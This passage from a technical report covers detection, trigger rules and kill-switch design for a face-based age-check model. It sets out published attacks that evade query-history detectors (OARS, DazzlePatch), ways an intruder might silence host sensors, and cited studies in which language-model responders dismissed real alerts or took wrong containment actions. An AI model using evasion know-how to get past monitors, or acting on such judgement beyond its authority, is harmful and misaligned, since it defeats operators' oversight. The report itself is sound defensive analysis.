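| 4. Attacker's third try | 110, 120, 129, 162, 169, 185, 62, 72 | 2 2 2 3 3 3 1 1 | 6 (flagged) |
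| 5. Honest visitor's retake, after moving slightly | 38, 42, 47, 88, 207, 223, 133, 121 | 0 0 0 1 4 4 2 2 | 5 (flagged) |

An attacker estimating the gradient can't easily avoid submitting very similar pictures, because they need to know how the score responds to small changes. Larger changes might get past the detector, but they would reveal less about how to alter the picture next.

The main difficulty is the honest visitor in the last row. People retake selfies because the first one was blurred or because they failed the check. About 18,400 adults a day look younger than the age-check company's challenge age. If half of them tried again and the detector flagged every retake, it would raise 9,200 false alarms a day. The true number would probably be lower, because hand movement and changing light make real retakes differ more than the toy ones. None of the studies below measured it.

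The detector doesn't need to keep photographs, because it can store Blacklight fingerprints instead. A million fingerprints take up about 2 GB, so the company would need less than half a gigabyte for a day's worth.

### The contest up to 2024

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed the first detector of this kind. A neural network turned each picture into a short list of numbers, and the detector measured how close each new list was to earlier ones from the same account. Chen and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 tiny pictures of things such as dogs and trucks. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures, which would be 200 a day at the age-check company. The defence cancelled an account after an alarm, which doesn't stop an attacker who has others.

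Blacklight detected attacks by comparing requests across all accounts. It caught most attacks after 2 to 6 requests, although one slow method took up to 48. When it rejected every request it flagged, attack success fell to 0%, with false alarms below 0.1%. The test images were of handwritten digits, traffic signs and everyday objects, but not faces. Li, Shan and colleagues extended the tests to eight kinds of attack in the 2022 version of *Blacklight*.

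Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* that every rejection gives the attacker useful information. Their method, OARS, first sends pictures with changes of different sizes to find the smallest change that the detector usually accepts. It then continues the search with changes of about that size and replaces any picture the detector rejects.

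OARS raised attack success from almost nothing to nearly 100% on several datasets. On one of them, CelebA-HQ, the model had to identify which of 307 celebrities a portrait showed. Blacklight had stopped every standard attack on this model, but with OARS between 73% and 100% of attempts succeeded, depending on the attack method. One method succeeded 98% of the time with only 167 requests on average. On CIFAR-10, a stricter threshold raised Blacklight's false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every OARS attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. At those rates, the age-check company would get 1,800 false alarms a day instead of 400, with little added protection.

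In *Query Provenance Analysis for Robust and Efficient Query-based Black-box Attack Defense*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) responded by examining whole groups of requests instead of pairs. Their detector links each request to the earlier one it most resembles. An attack grows into a large tree, because the attacker tries many pictures around one point, moves to a better point and starts again. Most honest requests have no links. The detector adds up the similarity of the links in each tree, picks out unusually high totals, and uses a small neural network to check the tree's shape. OARS can keep each pair of pictures different enough to pass, but the tree's total similarity still grows.

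On average, OARS succeeded in 4.08% of attempts against query provenance analysis, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA, another fingerprint detector. On the faces in CelebA-HQ, its success rate against query provenance analysis was between 0% and 8%. In tests without OARS, query provenance analysis raised no false alarms on these faces and caught attacks after about 18 or 19 requests. These are the best results for faces in any of these studies, but the legitimate requests were separate portraits, not selfies retaken a few seconds later.

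### Results from 2025 and 2026

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked at the changes between pictures instead of the pictures themselves. Their detector, GWAD, subtracts each request from the next and computes the cosine of the angle between successive changes. Suppose an attacker adds three random patterns, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, to the same picture. Random patterns with thousands of values have nearly the same length and are almost at right angles to each other, so

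$$\frac{(u_2-u_1)\cdot(u_3-u_2)}{\|u_2-u_1\|\,\|u_3-u_2\|}\approx\frac{-\|u\|^2}{\sqrt2\,\|u\|\cdot\sqrt2\,\|u\|}=-\frac12.$$

One common attack repeatedly produces values near −0.5, while those for ordinary pictures vary widely. GWAD collects 256 values and uses a neural network to check whether they resemble an attack. It detected more than 99% of attack sequences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects and animals. Park and colleagues also tested it on a dataset of heads from films. Because GWAD depends on the order of requests, a server with thousands of simultaneous visitors would first have to group related requests.

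In June 2026, Ali, Azad and colleagues reported in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that they had beaten GWAD, query provenance analysis and AdvQDet, three detectors that had largely resisted OARS. GWAD failed against an ordinary attack, which succeeded on 99.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures even against a version of GWAD that needed only 16 values.

For the other two, Ali and colleagues designed an attack called DazzlePatch. For every request, it keeps the centre of the picture and replaces the border with one from a new, unrelated photograph, so the requests look different to the detector. The attacker refines the centre over many requests, then restores the original border. In the table, the usual limit lets each pixel change by up to 5% of the brightness range, and the larger limits go up to 9%. Each new run attacks only the pictures on which earlier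 runs failed.

| Detector | Success after one run, usual limit | After repeated runs, usual limit | After further runs, larger limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQDet | 21% | 39% | 75.5% |
| Query provenance analysis | 34.5% | 54.5% | 87.5% |

Query provenance analysis flagged only 2.6% of the requests in the first run. The figures for larger changes to the picture matter for an age check because usually nobody is looking at the picture to notice such changes.

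Ali and colleagues ran their attacks only on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the results might differ for a face system. The age-check company could fingerprint only the aligned face, without the background. The attacker would then have to swap parts of the face or hair, which may disrupt the age estimate. But aligned faces resemble each other far more than pictures from different ImageNet classes do, and that similarity can cause false alarms. In the supplement to the evaluation, AdvQDet wrongly flagged 97% of pictures of one kind of skin cancer and 85% of pictures of one speed-limit sign. AdvQDet also answers a flagged request with the prediction it stored for the most similar earlier picture, so a false alarm could give a minor an adult's result.

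Cropping each picture at random before prediction cut the success of attacks on the detectors by up to 26.5%. Ali and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see the model's scores, but a company that returns only "over 25" or "not over 25" doesn't reveal them.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations*, came closest to solving the problem of retakes. Their detector collects similar requests and tests whether the model's confidence scores are related over time. An attacker chooses each picture based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift, whereas the scores for someone sitting in front of a camera should vary without a trend. In a test with 100 harmless sequences of camera stills, Blacklight flagged all 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings.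 The new detector flagged none and caught all 100 attack sequences. In mixed streams of ImageNet pictures and camera stills, however, its false-alarm rate averaged 6%.

The tests did not include a face dataset, and a visitor who moves a lamp closer between selfies might also cause a steady drift. The detector ignores groups of fewer than 15 similar requests. Few people take 15 selfies to get into one website, so this minimum may protect honest visitors as much as the statistical test does.

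*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) presents an attack that adds randomness to its requests. Blacklight detected none of these attacks on ImageNet, although it caught 95% to 100% of the rival attacks. Blacklight would still catch careless attackers, but a company using it shouldn't assume that no alarms means no attacks.

### What these detectors miss

Chen and colleagues acknowledged from the start that query history can't reveal an attack prepared on another model, such as the copy in the age-check company's app. The finished image arrives as a single request, so there are no earlier requests to compare it with. Query history also can't reveal the use of a parent's photograph or an injected video of an adult, because neither requires repeated queries.

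Attacks that use few requests are also hard to catch. Query provenance analysis waits until a tree has more than 15 requests, but some attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded within 10. When Li, Shan and colleagues thinned recorded attacks to 10 requests each, Blacklight caught all of one kind but only 31% of another.

Most detectors clear their stored fingerprints periodically, often once a day, so an attacker can stop after the first alarm and resume the next day. Li, Zhang and colleagues calculated that a typical attack would take 333 days this way, because the attacker could send only about 20 requests a day before triggering the detector. DazzlePatch undermines this calculation because its runs last 700 requests and query provenance analysis flagged very few of them.

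The same methods can detect some attempts to copy a model. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes a copying method that slightly alters earlier pictures to get more informative answers, so it also sends many near-identical pictures. These methods would miss a rival who sends 100,000 ordinary photographs, because those are not altered copies of one another.

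A detector that judges each picture separately could, in principle, catch an adversarial image that arrives without any history. Chen and colleagues write that this has proven difficult, and that most published defences against adversarial images had significant flaws. One reason is that an attacker who knows about the detector can look for an image that fools both it and the model. Chen and colleagues also note that some researchers accept a false-alarm rate of about 5% for such detectors, which would mean 10,000 false alarms a day at the age-check company. That is far too many for an automatic switch, and there is little reason to think the remaining alarms would be reliable.

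### Sensors on the host

A host intrusion sensor is a program that records file changes, new processes, logins and network connections on a server. It can also report when a program reads the model's weights.

Model servers suit this kind of monitoring because their normal behaviour is regular. The serving software reads the weights when it starts, answers requests through the gateway, and writes logs. The company can set alarms for any other program that opens the weights file, for serving software that starts a command shell, or for an administrator who logs in from an unfamiliar place. It can also watch the volume of outgoing data. If the model file is 250 MB and each answer is at most a kilobyte, a stolen copy is larger than a day's answers combined.

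Each of these events can have an innocent cause. Backup software reads the weights, a new release changes files and starts processes, and engineers travel. The company can reduce false alarms by giving the sensor a schedule of planned work, but an intruder who learns the release schedule can avoid detection by attacking during a release.

There is much less evidence on how well such sensors would work here. None of the detector studies above tested one, and a detection rate from an office network wouldn't carry over to a model server, because it depends on the sensor's rules and on what else the machine does. The company would have to measure its own rates. Even a very accurate sensor can produce mostly false alarms. If the company's servers record a million events a day and the sensor wrongly flags one in 100,000, it will raise ten false alarms a day. If there is one real intrusion a year,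 that is 3,650 false alarms for each intrusion.

Linking events makes an attack easier to detect. An unfamiliar login, followed by a new process reading the weights and then a 250 MB upload, is much stronger evidence than any one of these events alone. Ali and colleagues trace query provenance analysis to an intrusion-detection technique that models the relationships between parts of a computer system to reconstruct what an intruder did.

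An intruder with administrator rights may be able to stop the sensor or delete its records, so the sensor should immediately send each report to a separate machine that the intruder's credentials don't give access to. That machine should raise an alarm if the reports stop, and somebody has to be available to receive the alarm, including at weekends.

A host sensor can't detect a mask held up to a camera because the evidence is in the pixels, which the sensor doesn't examine. The server receives an ordinary connection, the serving software runs as usual, and no files change. The sensor may also miss a Rowhammer attack, which changes no files, although it might detect the unfamiliar program that carries it out. The company can't install such a sensor on its visitors' phones, so it learns little from host sensors about tampering with the app.

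The table below also includes the liveness, camera and integrity checks because a trigger rule may have to combine them with the signals from query history and the host.

| Signal | What it covers | How fast it reports | How an intruder might silence it | How much an alarm proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query history | Trial-and-error searches on the server, and some model copying | After 2 to about 50 similar requests, if it works | Vary the borders, or search on another model | Someone sent similar pictures, perhaps retakes |
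| Single-image detector | Adversarial images | At once | Find an image that also fools the detector | Very little |
| Liveness check | False objects in front of the camera | Within seconds | Use an unfamiliar kind of fake | That one check may be false |
| Virtual-camera check | Some injected video | During the visit | Falsify the browser's measurements | Little, because many genuine cameras fail |
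| Hash of the weights | Changes to the model file or the weights in memory | At the next check | Take control of the machine and report the expected hash | The weights differ from the approved release, but not why |
| Known-answer test | Changes that affect predictions | At the next test | Recognize the test pictures | Something in the serving path has changed |
| Unexpected read of the weights | Theft of the model | Within seconds | Stop the sensor, or read the weights through the serving software | A program read the file, perhaps for a backup |
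| File change or new process | Break-ins and tampering | Within seconds | Stop the sensor, or use approved tools | Something unplanned ran, perhaps a repair |
| Unusual login | Stolen credentials | Within seconds | Log in from a familiar machine | Little, until the account's owner denies it |
| Unusual network traffic | Theft of weights or face images | Within minutes | Send the data slowly | Data left the server, but not necessarily what it was |
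| Silence from a sensor | An intruder who has disabled it | After a missed report | Send false reports | The sensor, the network or the machine has failed |

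## Deciding which alarms should suspend predictions

A trigger rule determines when alarms suspend the model. The simplest rule, suspending it at the first alarm, would make the age-check company's service unusable because real attacks are so rare that most alarms are false, as are most alarms from the host's sensors.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 20 of the company's 200,000 daily checks are attacks. Its detector flags 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest checks, which would be excellent for a liveness check.

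| | Checks per day | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 20 | 19.8 |
| Honest checks | 199,980 | 200 |
| Total | 200,000 | about 220 |

Only 9% of the alarms are real. An alarm arrives every six or seven minutes, so a company that suspended the model each time would rarely have it running.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer break-ins. In his example, a small network writes a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, the share of real alarms would still be 58%. The false-alarm rate affects this share far more than the detection rate does, and the same is true of the age check. If the company's detector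 caught 70% of attacks instead of 99%, the share of real alarms would fall from 9% to 6.5%. If it raised a tenth as many false alarms, the share would rise to 50%.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* proves that lowering the false-alarm rate of query-history detection also lowers the upper limit on the share of attack queries the detector can catch. No realistic improvement to the detector would make the one-alarm rule workable, because even at one false alarm per million checks, the company would still have 73 false suspensions a year.

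Even a real alarm may concern only one false face, so the trigger rule should look for evidence of something larger.

### Counting alarms

One option is to suspend only when several alarms arrive close together. The detector raises 200 false alarms a day, and a day has 144 ten-minute windows, so the average is $\lambda = 200/144 \approx 1.39$ per window. If false alarms occur independently and at a steady rate, their number $N$ follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least $k$ in one window is

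$$P(N \ge k) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i}{i!}.$$

A year has 52,560 windows, which gives these results:

| Alarms required | Chance per window | False suspensions per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 8,600 |
| 5 | 1.4% | 730 |
| 7 | 0.06% | 31 |
| 8 | 0.01% | 5 |
| 9 | 0.0015% | 0.8 |

Requiring eight alarms looks reasonable, but the estimate of five false suspensions a year assumes that the host counts alarms in fixed windows, such as 12:00 to 12:10. If the host instead counts alarms over the previous ten minutes whenever a new one arrives, it will also catch bursts that straddle two fixed windows, and will have about 30 false suspensions a year. Requiring nine alarms would bring that back down to about five.

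Because traffic also varies, the threshold should rise and fall with the number of checks. If the company had twice its average traffic for six hours a day, the eight-alarm rule would produce about 100 false suspensions a year in those hours alone.

The assumption of independence is the weakest. For example, a phone maker might release a faulty camera update that causes the detector to wrongly flag 5% of checks from the affected phone. If one visitor in ten uses that phone, this adds about seven false alarms to every window, and the eight-alarm rule trips in more than half of the windows. The update would probably lead the company to suspend its model within half an hour.

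*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposed set of rules for automated cyber defence, addresses a similar problem. In one of its scenarios, a defence program mistakes an approved file transfer for ransomware and cuts off a server that customers need. To prevent this, the rules require human approval whenever information about planned changes is missing or out of date. This helps with the company's own releases, but a phone maker may not announce an update. The company should also check whether the alarms come mostly from one phone model or browser version. That pattern would suggest an update but not prove it, since a tool for injecting false video may work on only one kind of phone.

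An attacker can also easily stay below the counting rule's threshold. If the attacker makes three attempts per window, the eight-alarm rule normally trips only if five false alarms occur in the same window. This happens in about 1.4% of windows, so an attacker who makes 18 attempts over an hour has only about an 8% chance of triggering a suspension.

A longer window works much better against this attacker. A rule that requires 20 alarms in an hour produces about four false suspensions a year and catches the same 18 attempts more than 99% of the time, although the attacker may have most of the hour before predictions are suspended. The company could run both rules, one for sudden bursts and one for slower attacks, and accept about nine false suspensions a year. Both rules would still miss someone who makes two attempts an hour.

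*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly argues that acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, and that ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times instead.

### Weighing the outage against the attack

A count alone doesn't show whether a suspension is worth its cost. Let $q$ be the probability that an attack is under way, given the evidence so far. Let $H$ be the harm that an hour's suspension would prevent if the attack is real, and $K$ the cost of an hour without the model. The company should suspend when

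$$qH > K, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad q > \frac{K}{H}.$$

*Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) uses a similar rule but counts the cost of responding only when there is no intrusion. Suspending a face model's predictions turns away honest visitors even during a real attack, so $K$ should be counted whether or not there is an attack.

$H$ is easy to overestimate. If the company already refuses every check that the detector flags, suspension prevents only the harm from attacks that the detector misses. At a 99% detection rate, suspension would stop about one more attack out of 100 attempts. Suspension is more useful when a burst of alarms suggests that many other attempts are getting through.

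Suppose, then, that someone releases a new injection tool, and the detector catches it only one time in ten. Eight alarms in a window, less the usual one or two false ones, would imply about 66 attempts, or 400 an hour, of which 360 succeed. If each minor who gets in costs the company and its clients \$30, the harm is \$10,800 an hour. An outage turns away about 8,300 visitors an hour, and if each costs \$1, the company should suspend only when

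$$q > \frac{8{,}300}{10{,}800} \approx 77\%.$$

To estimate $q$, the company needs to know how often such attacks happen. If attacks trip the eight-alarm rule ten times a year and chance trips it five times, $q$ is 10/15, or 67%, which is too low to justify suspending predictions on the count alone. Attacks would have to trip the rule at least 17 times a year, and a company that has just opened doesn't know whether the true number is two or 50.

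Which alarms should suspend predictions depends greatly on what the face model is used for. The figures below are only illustrative, but the differences between the rows are large enough that they would remain even if the figures were considerably wrong.

| Use | Cost of an hour's outage | Harm prevented in an hour, if the attack is real | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone | \$0.25, for typing a passcode | \$500, from a thief using banking apps | 0.05% |
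| Border gates | \$5,000, for 1,000 travellers queueing at staffed desks | \$100,000, from one person entering on another's passport | 5% |
| Age check | \$8,300, for visitors turned away | \$10,800, from minors getting in | 77% |

A phone can switch to its passcode on very slight suspicion because the owner barely notices. Border gates also have a good fallback as long as officers are on duty, but a queue of a thousand people is a serious drawback. The age check needs the strongest evidence because its visitors leave when it is suspended. If half of them could easily prove their age another way, the probability needed to justify suspension would fall to about 38%. If the client websites fail open, suspension lets in every minor who arrives, so $H$ is negative and the company should not suspend predictions for this kind of attack.

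In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues also count the costs of developing and running the detector and of responding to alarms by hand or automatically. Ulvila and Gaffney warn that companies rarely share their costs and recommend that each organization work out its own. In one of their examples, missing an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. The detector is then useful only if intrusions make up between about one in 15 million and one in 140 sessions. If they are rarer, it is cheapest to ignore every alarm, and if they are more common, it is cheapest to treat every session as an intrusion, whether or not there is an alarm.

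### Evidence that is enough by itself

Most alarms should only add to the evidence. The easiest way to combine them is with odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a particular check is an attack are 20 to 199,980, or about 1 to 10,000. The company's detector flags an attack 990 times as often as an honest check, since 99% divided by 0.1% is 990. One alarm therefore raises the odds to about 1 to 10, which is the 9% probability found earlier. If a second detector is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, an alarm from it multiplies the odds by 990 again, raising the probability to about 99%.

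Ulvila and Gaffney found that two independent detectors usually cost less than the better one alone, even when the other is worse in every respect. When intrusions are very rare, it is best to respond only if both raise an alarm. When they are more common, an alarm from either is enough.

But real detectors often make the same mistakes. A faulty camera update could set off both the liveness check and the virtual-camera check, and multiplying by 990 twice would then be badly wrong. Signals that share few innocent causes, such as an unfamiliar login and a changed weights file, are safer to combine.

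If the signature check on the weights fails, the company should suspend predictions while somebody finds out why, without first estimating the probability of an attack. The failure can have innocent causes, such as an interrupted copy, a damaged disk or a botched release, but in every case the server has a model that nobody approved. Ulvila and Gaffney similarly conclude that responding to a detector that never raises false alarms is always right, however rare intrusions are, even though they assume that it catches only 30% of them.

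| Evidence | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Failed signature or hash on one server's weights | Isolate that server at once |
| Failed signature in shared storage, or on several servers | Suspend the model at once |
| Wrong scores on known-answer tests, twice in a row | Isolate the server, or suspend if others fail too |
| Stolen credentials that could change the model | Suspend until someone has checked the model and the serving software |
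| A burst of liveness, virtual-camera or query-history alarms | Add it to the evidence, and require another check |
| One unfamiliar login, or silence from a sensor | Add it to the evidence, and call someone |

### A ladder of responses

Suspension is the most disruptive of several responses, and the company should usually try something milder first:

| Response | What it suits | Who is affected |
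|---|---|---|
| Refuse the check | One suspicious picture | One visitor |
| Ask for another check | Repeated doubts, or a burst of alarms | One visitor, or everyone for a while |
| Block an account | A stolen key, or a search for adversarial images | Everyone who uses that account |
| Isolate a server | Signs of tampering on one machine | Nobody, if the other servers have room |
| Suspend the model | Tampering everywhere, or an attack that milder steps can't stop | Everyone |

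Asking for another check should come up more often in discussions of kill switches. When the eight-alarm rule trips, the company could ask every visitor for a second form of proof until someone has looked at the alarms. Some visitors will leave, but many fewer than if the company turned everyone away.

Blocking accounts works best when accounts are hard to get. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* cites a defence that can force an attacker to create up to 65 accounts to copy one model. Creating that many is much harder if each account requires a signed contract than if it requires only an email address. At the age-check company, each account belongs to a client website, so blocking it also cuts off that site's honest visitors.

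Isolating a server is a good response to tampering because the other servers may have clean copies. It does nothing against fake faces, because every server runs the same model and will make the same mistake.

*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) gives some mathematical support for a ladder of responses. In its model, a defender uses counts of security alerts and login attempts to update the probability that an intrusion has begun. The defender can take three actions, in a fixed order: revoke user certificates, block suspicious addresses, and close the gateway to everyone. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the best policy takes each action when the probability passes a threshold, and that later actions have thresholds at least as high as earlier ones. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) proves the simpler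 result for a single action.

The proof requires, among other things, that the alerts follow a suitable pattern, for example that higher counts are more likely during an intrusion. In Hammar and Stadler's test network, alerts from the two more skilled attackers mostly overlapped with those from ordinary activity, so the probability would rise slowly however well the defender chose the thresholds. The fixed order also doesn't suit a face model, because a company that finds a bad signature in shared storage shouldn't work through four milder responses first.

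Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, notes that earlier response systems with proofs of optimality had been tested only analytically or in simulation. His own tests use a working copy of a network, which is a clear improvement, but this emulation does not include frustrated visitors with poor webcams.

### Automatic or human-confirmed suspension

The main argument for automatic suspension is speed. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), Australian government guidance on software that collects logs and automates responses, notes that automation can match the speed of attackers who also use automation. The guidance warns that badly configured automation can mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack and disrupt the service. It says such software suits only organizations with both an experienced security team and a well-established way of analyzing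 their logs.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared human and automatic responses in a simulation of a large company's network. In one arrangement, a person reviewed every alert. In the other, a language model isolated an account or machine if it was at least 80% confident of an attack, dismissed alerts it considered harmless, and left the rest to a person.

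| | Human review | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic containment took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity. Raising the required confidence to 95% cut this to 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them against harmless activity. The time saved matters because the age-check company makes about 4,000 predictions in the slower median time of 28.7 minutes and 1,200 in the automatic system's 8.9 minutes. But the two medians cover different sets of attacks, and the automatic system contained only about half as many, probably because the model could dismiss alerts as well as act on them. In a related test, Canale found that language models closed between a third and a half of the alerts with evidence of a real attack. A host could get much of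 the speed without missing attacks this way by letting software isolate machines but not dismiss alerts.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) found the opposite fault in four language models that investigated simulated break-ins where attackers had planted misleading text. The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but took at least one wrong action in 45% to 82.5% of the incidents. GPT-5.2 acted in every incident, on average at the fourth of 15 steps. Newer models may show more restraint, and the scoring penalized wrong actions but not failure to contain an attack. Even so, a model's ability to recognize attacks is poor evidence that it can judge when to shut something down. A fixed rule, such as suspending predictions when a signature check fails, is also much easier to test.

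People can use context that the detector lacks, and might connect a flood of alarms with a phone update they read about that morning. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) recommends human approval when a response may interrupt legitimate service or when the evidence is weak, and both conditions apply to a burst of camera alarms. It also advises recording the decision separately from the result, because a person may approve an action that then fails.

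Human approval loses much of its value if people have to give it too often. Axelsson cites research on power stations, paper mills and ships suggesting that most operators lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. At the age-check company, 91% of alarms are false. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that frequent requests for approval lead to complacency. It supports more automation when an action is reversible, when there isn't time for competent review, or when delay helps the attacker. Suspension is only partly reversible, because the company can turn the model back on but can't bring back the visitors who left.

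Suspending predictions is easier to justify at night. Suppose traffic at 4 a.m. is a quarter of the average and the attack from the worked example continues at the same pace. An hour's outage then costs about \$2,100, and the probability of an attack needed to justify suspension falls from 77% to 19%. Eight alarms are also stronger evidence than at midday, because fewer honest visitors are there to set off false ones. A person may also take hours to respond instead of minutes. The same delay can occur on weekends, and the Hugging Face intruder was active over one.

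The age-check company should therefore suspend predictions automatically, at any hour, if a signature check fails in shared storage or someone steals credentials that allow changes to the model. A burst of camera alarms should automatically trigger a second check for every visitor and a call to the person on duty, who decides whether to suspend. If nobody answers within ten minutes at night, the host should suspend the model.

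## Building the switch

A trigger rule only determines whether predictions should stop. The switch then has to stop them, possibly on machines that an intruder controls. Standards and laws call for some operators to be able to turn a system off, but leave the mechanism almost entirely to them.

### What standards and laws ask for

The closest standard is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies use and other organizations can adopt. Its control IR-4(5) calls for "a configurable capability to automatically disable the system" when security violations on the organization's own list occur. NIST's examples include attacks that have compromised the system's integrity or extracted the organization's information. The age-check company would list a failed signature check in shared storage and the theft of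 credentials that can change the model. It has less reason to list data theft, because suspension can't recover stolen data.

NIST warns that automatically disabling a system may conflict with the need to keep operations going. The organization chooses a response to each class of incident in advance under a neighbouring control, IR-4(3). The options include shutdown, gradual degradation, manual work, and a special mode for use during attacks. The age-check company should therefore decide what visitors will get instead of a prediction before it connects the switch.

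Tampering and suspicious pictures fall under different controls. STIG Viewer's *Automated Response to Integrity Violations* reproduces SI-7(5), which calls for an automatic response to unauthorized changes, such as reversing the change, halting the system or raising an alert. An invalid signature on the model's weights therefore justifies a halt. Cloudaware's *SI-4(7) System Monitoring* reproduces a control for suspicious events in general, under which the organization notifies named staff and takes the "least-disruptive actions" that will end the event. This supports responding to a burst of camera alarms with a second check for each visitor.

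NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, is less specific. It recommends that organizations have a way to override or deactivate an AI system whose performance or results don't fit its intended use, and that they make someone responsible for doing so.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing such a system be able, where appropriate, to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. Its *Article 15* requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs, including, where appropriate, measures to detect and respond to adversarial images. It also mentions fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts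 operation when anomalies occur. Neither article requires suspension to be automatic.

Many face models fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *Biometrics* lists remote identification, emotion recognition, and categorization by sensitive attributes such as ethnic origin as high-risk. It places phone unlocking, bank logins and age estimation outside the category, so these two articles don't require the age-check company to build a switch.

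*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, applies the requirements to high-risk biometric systems from December 2, 2027. The date is August 2, 2028 for AI in products that certain other EU laws cover, such as safety components. Systems on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

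The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require companies to be able to stop a system's predictions and cut off its users. It would apply to few, if any, facial-analysis models, because it covers only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, from companies that offer access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

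### Where to stop the predictions

An operator can stop predictions at several points between the visitor and the hardware. The table covers the case where an intruder has administrator rights on the serving machine but not on the gateway or any other machine.

| Stopping point | What happens | Who can still get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Application flag | The serving software reads a setting and refuses requests | Anyone the intruder chooses, because the intruder can change the setting back |
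| Gateway | The gateway refuses every request before it reaches the model | The intruder, by sending pictures to the model from inside the network |
| Serving process | A supervisor program ends the process that runs the model | The intruder, by starting it again |
| Decryption key | A separate machine withholds the key to the encrypted weights | Nobody once the process has ended, unless the intruder saved the key or the decrypted weights |
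| Power or hardware | Someone cuts the power | Nobody on that machine, but stolen weights still work elsewhere |

The application flag is the easiest to build. It works well enough when the attack comes through the camera and nobody has broken into the server. It is nearly useless against tampering, and tampering is the best reason to suspend predictions automatically.

Stopping requests at the gateway is much better. The intruder can still query the model privately, but no client receives an altered prediction. For an age check, this prevents most of the harm, which comes from websites acting on false results. If the intruder also controls the gateway, only the client websites can still reject the predictions.

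Withholding the decryption key does not stop a model that is already running, because its decrypted weights are in memory. The company also has to end the process. Cutting the power does this reliably, but it erases the memory, including any bits that Rowhammer flipped, which investigators would need to see. The company should first stop answers at the gateway, then copy the server's memory, and only then end the process and withhold the key.

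### A permit that expires

A switch that sends a "stop" command fails if the command doesn't arrive. The intruder may block it, the network may be down, or the company may have forgotten that a server exists. Under SI-17, NIST asks organizations to decide beforehand what should happen after failures such as a loss of communications.

A lease makes stopping the default. The model answers only while it holds a short-lived signed permit, so silence stops it. File systems have used leases since the 1980s so that a crashed computer can't prevent others from changing a file indefinitely. For the age-check company, a lease could work as follows:

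1. A small separate machine, the permit server, holds a private signing key. The serving machines and the gateway have only the matching public key, so they can check permits but can't make them.
2. Every 20 seconds, each serving machine sends the permit server its name, the hash of the model it has loaded, and a new random number.
3. The permit server checks that the model isn't suspended and that the hash belongs to an approved release. It then signs these details together with the time and a limit of 60 seconds.
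4. The serving machine checks the signature and the random number, which stops anyone from reusing an old permit. It counts the 60 seconds from the moment it sent the request, so a slow reply can't extend the permit.
5. The serving machine checks that the permit is still valid before it runs the model, and again before it releases the answer.
6. To suspend the model, the permit server stops signing.

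In pseudocode:

```
PERMIT SERVER, for each request:
    if suspended or hash is not approved: send nothing
    else: send sign(server, hash, number, time, 60 seconds)

SERVING MACHINE, every 20 seconds:
    number = new random number
    asked = seconds since start-up
    permit = request_permit(server, hash, number)
    if permit is genuine and contains number:
        valid_until = asked + 60

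SERVING MACHINE, for each picture:
    if no permit or seconds since start-up >= valid_until: refuse
    answer = model(picture)
    if seconds since start-up >= valid_until: refuse
    return answer and permit
```

Changing the machine's date doesn't affect a count of seconds since start-up. However, the count may leave out the time a virtual machine spends paused, so the company should discard the permit whenever a machine resumes.

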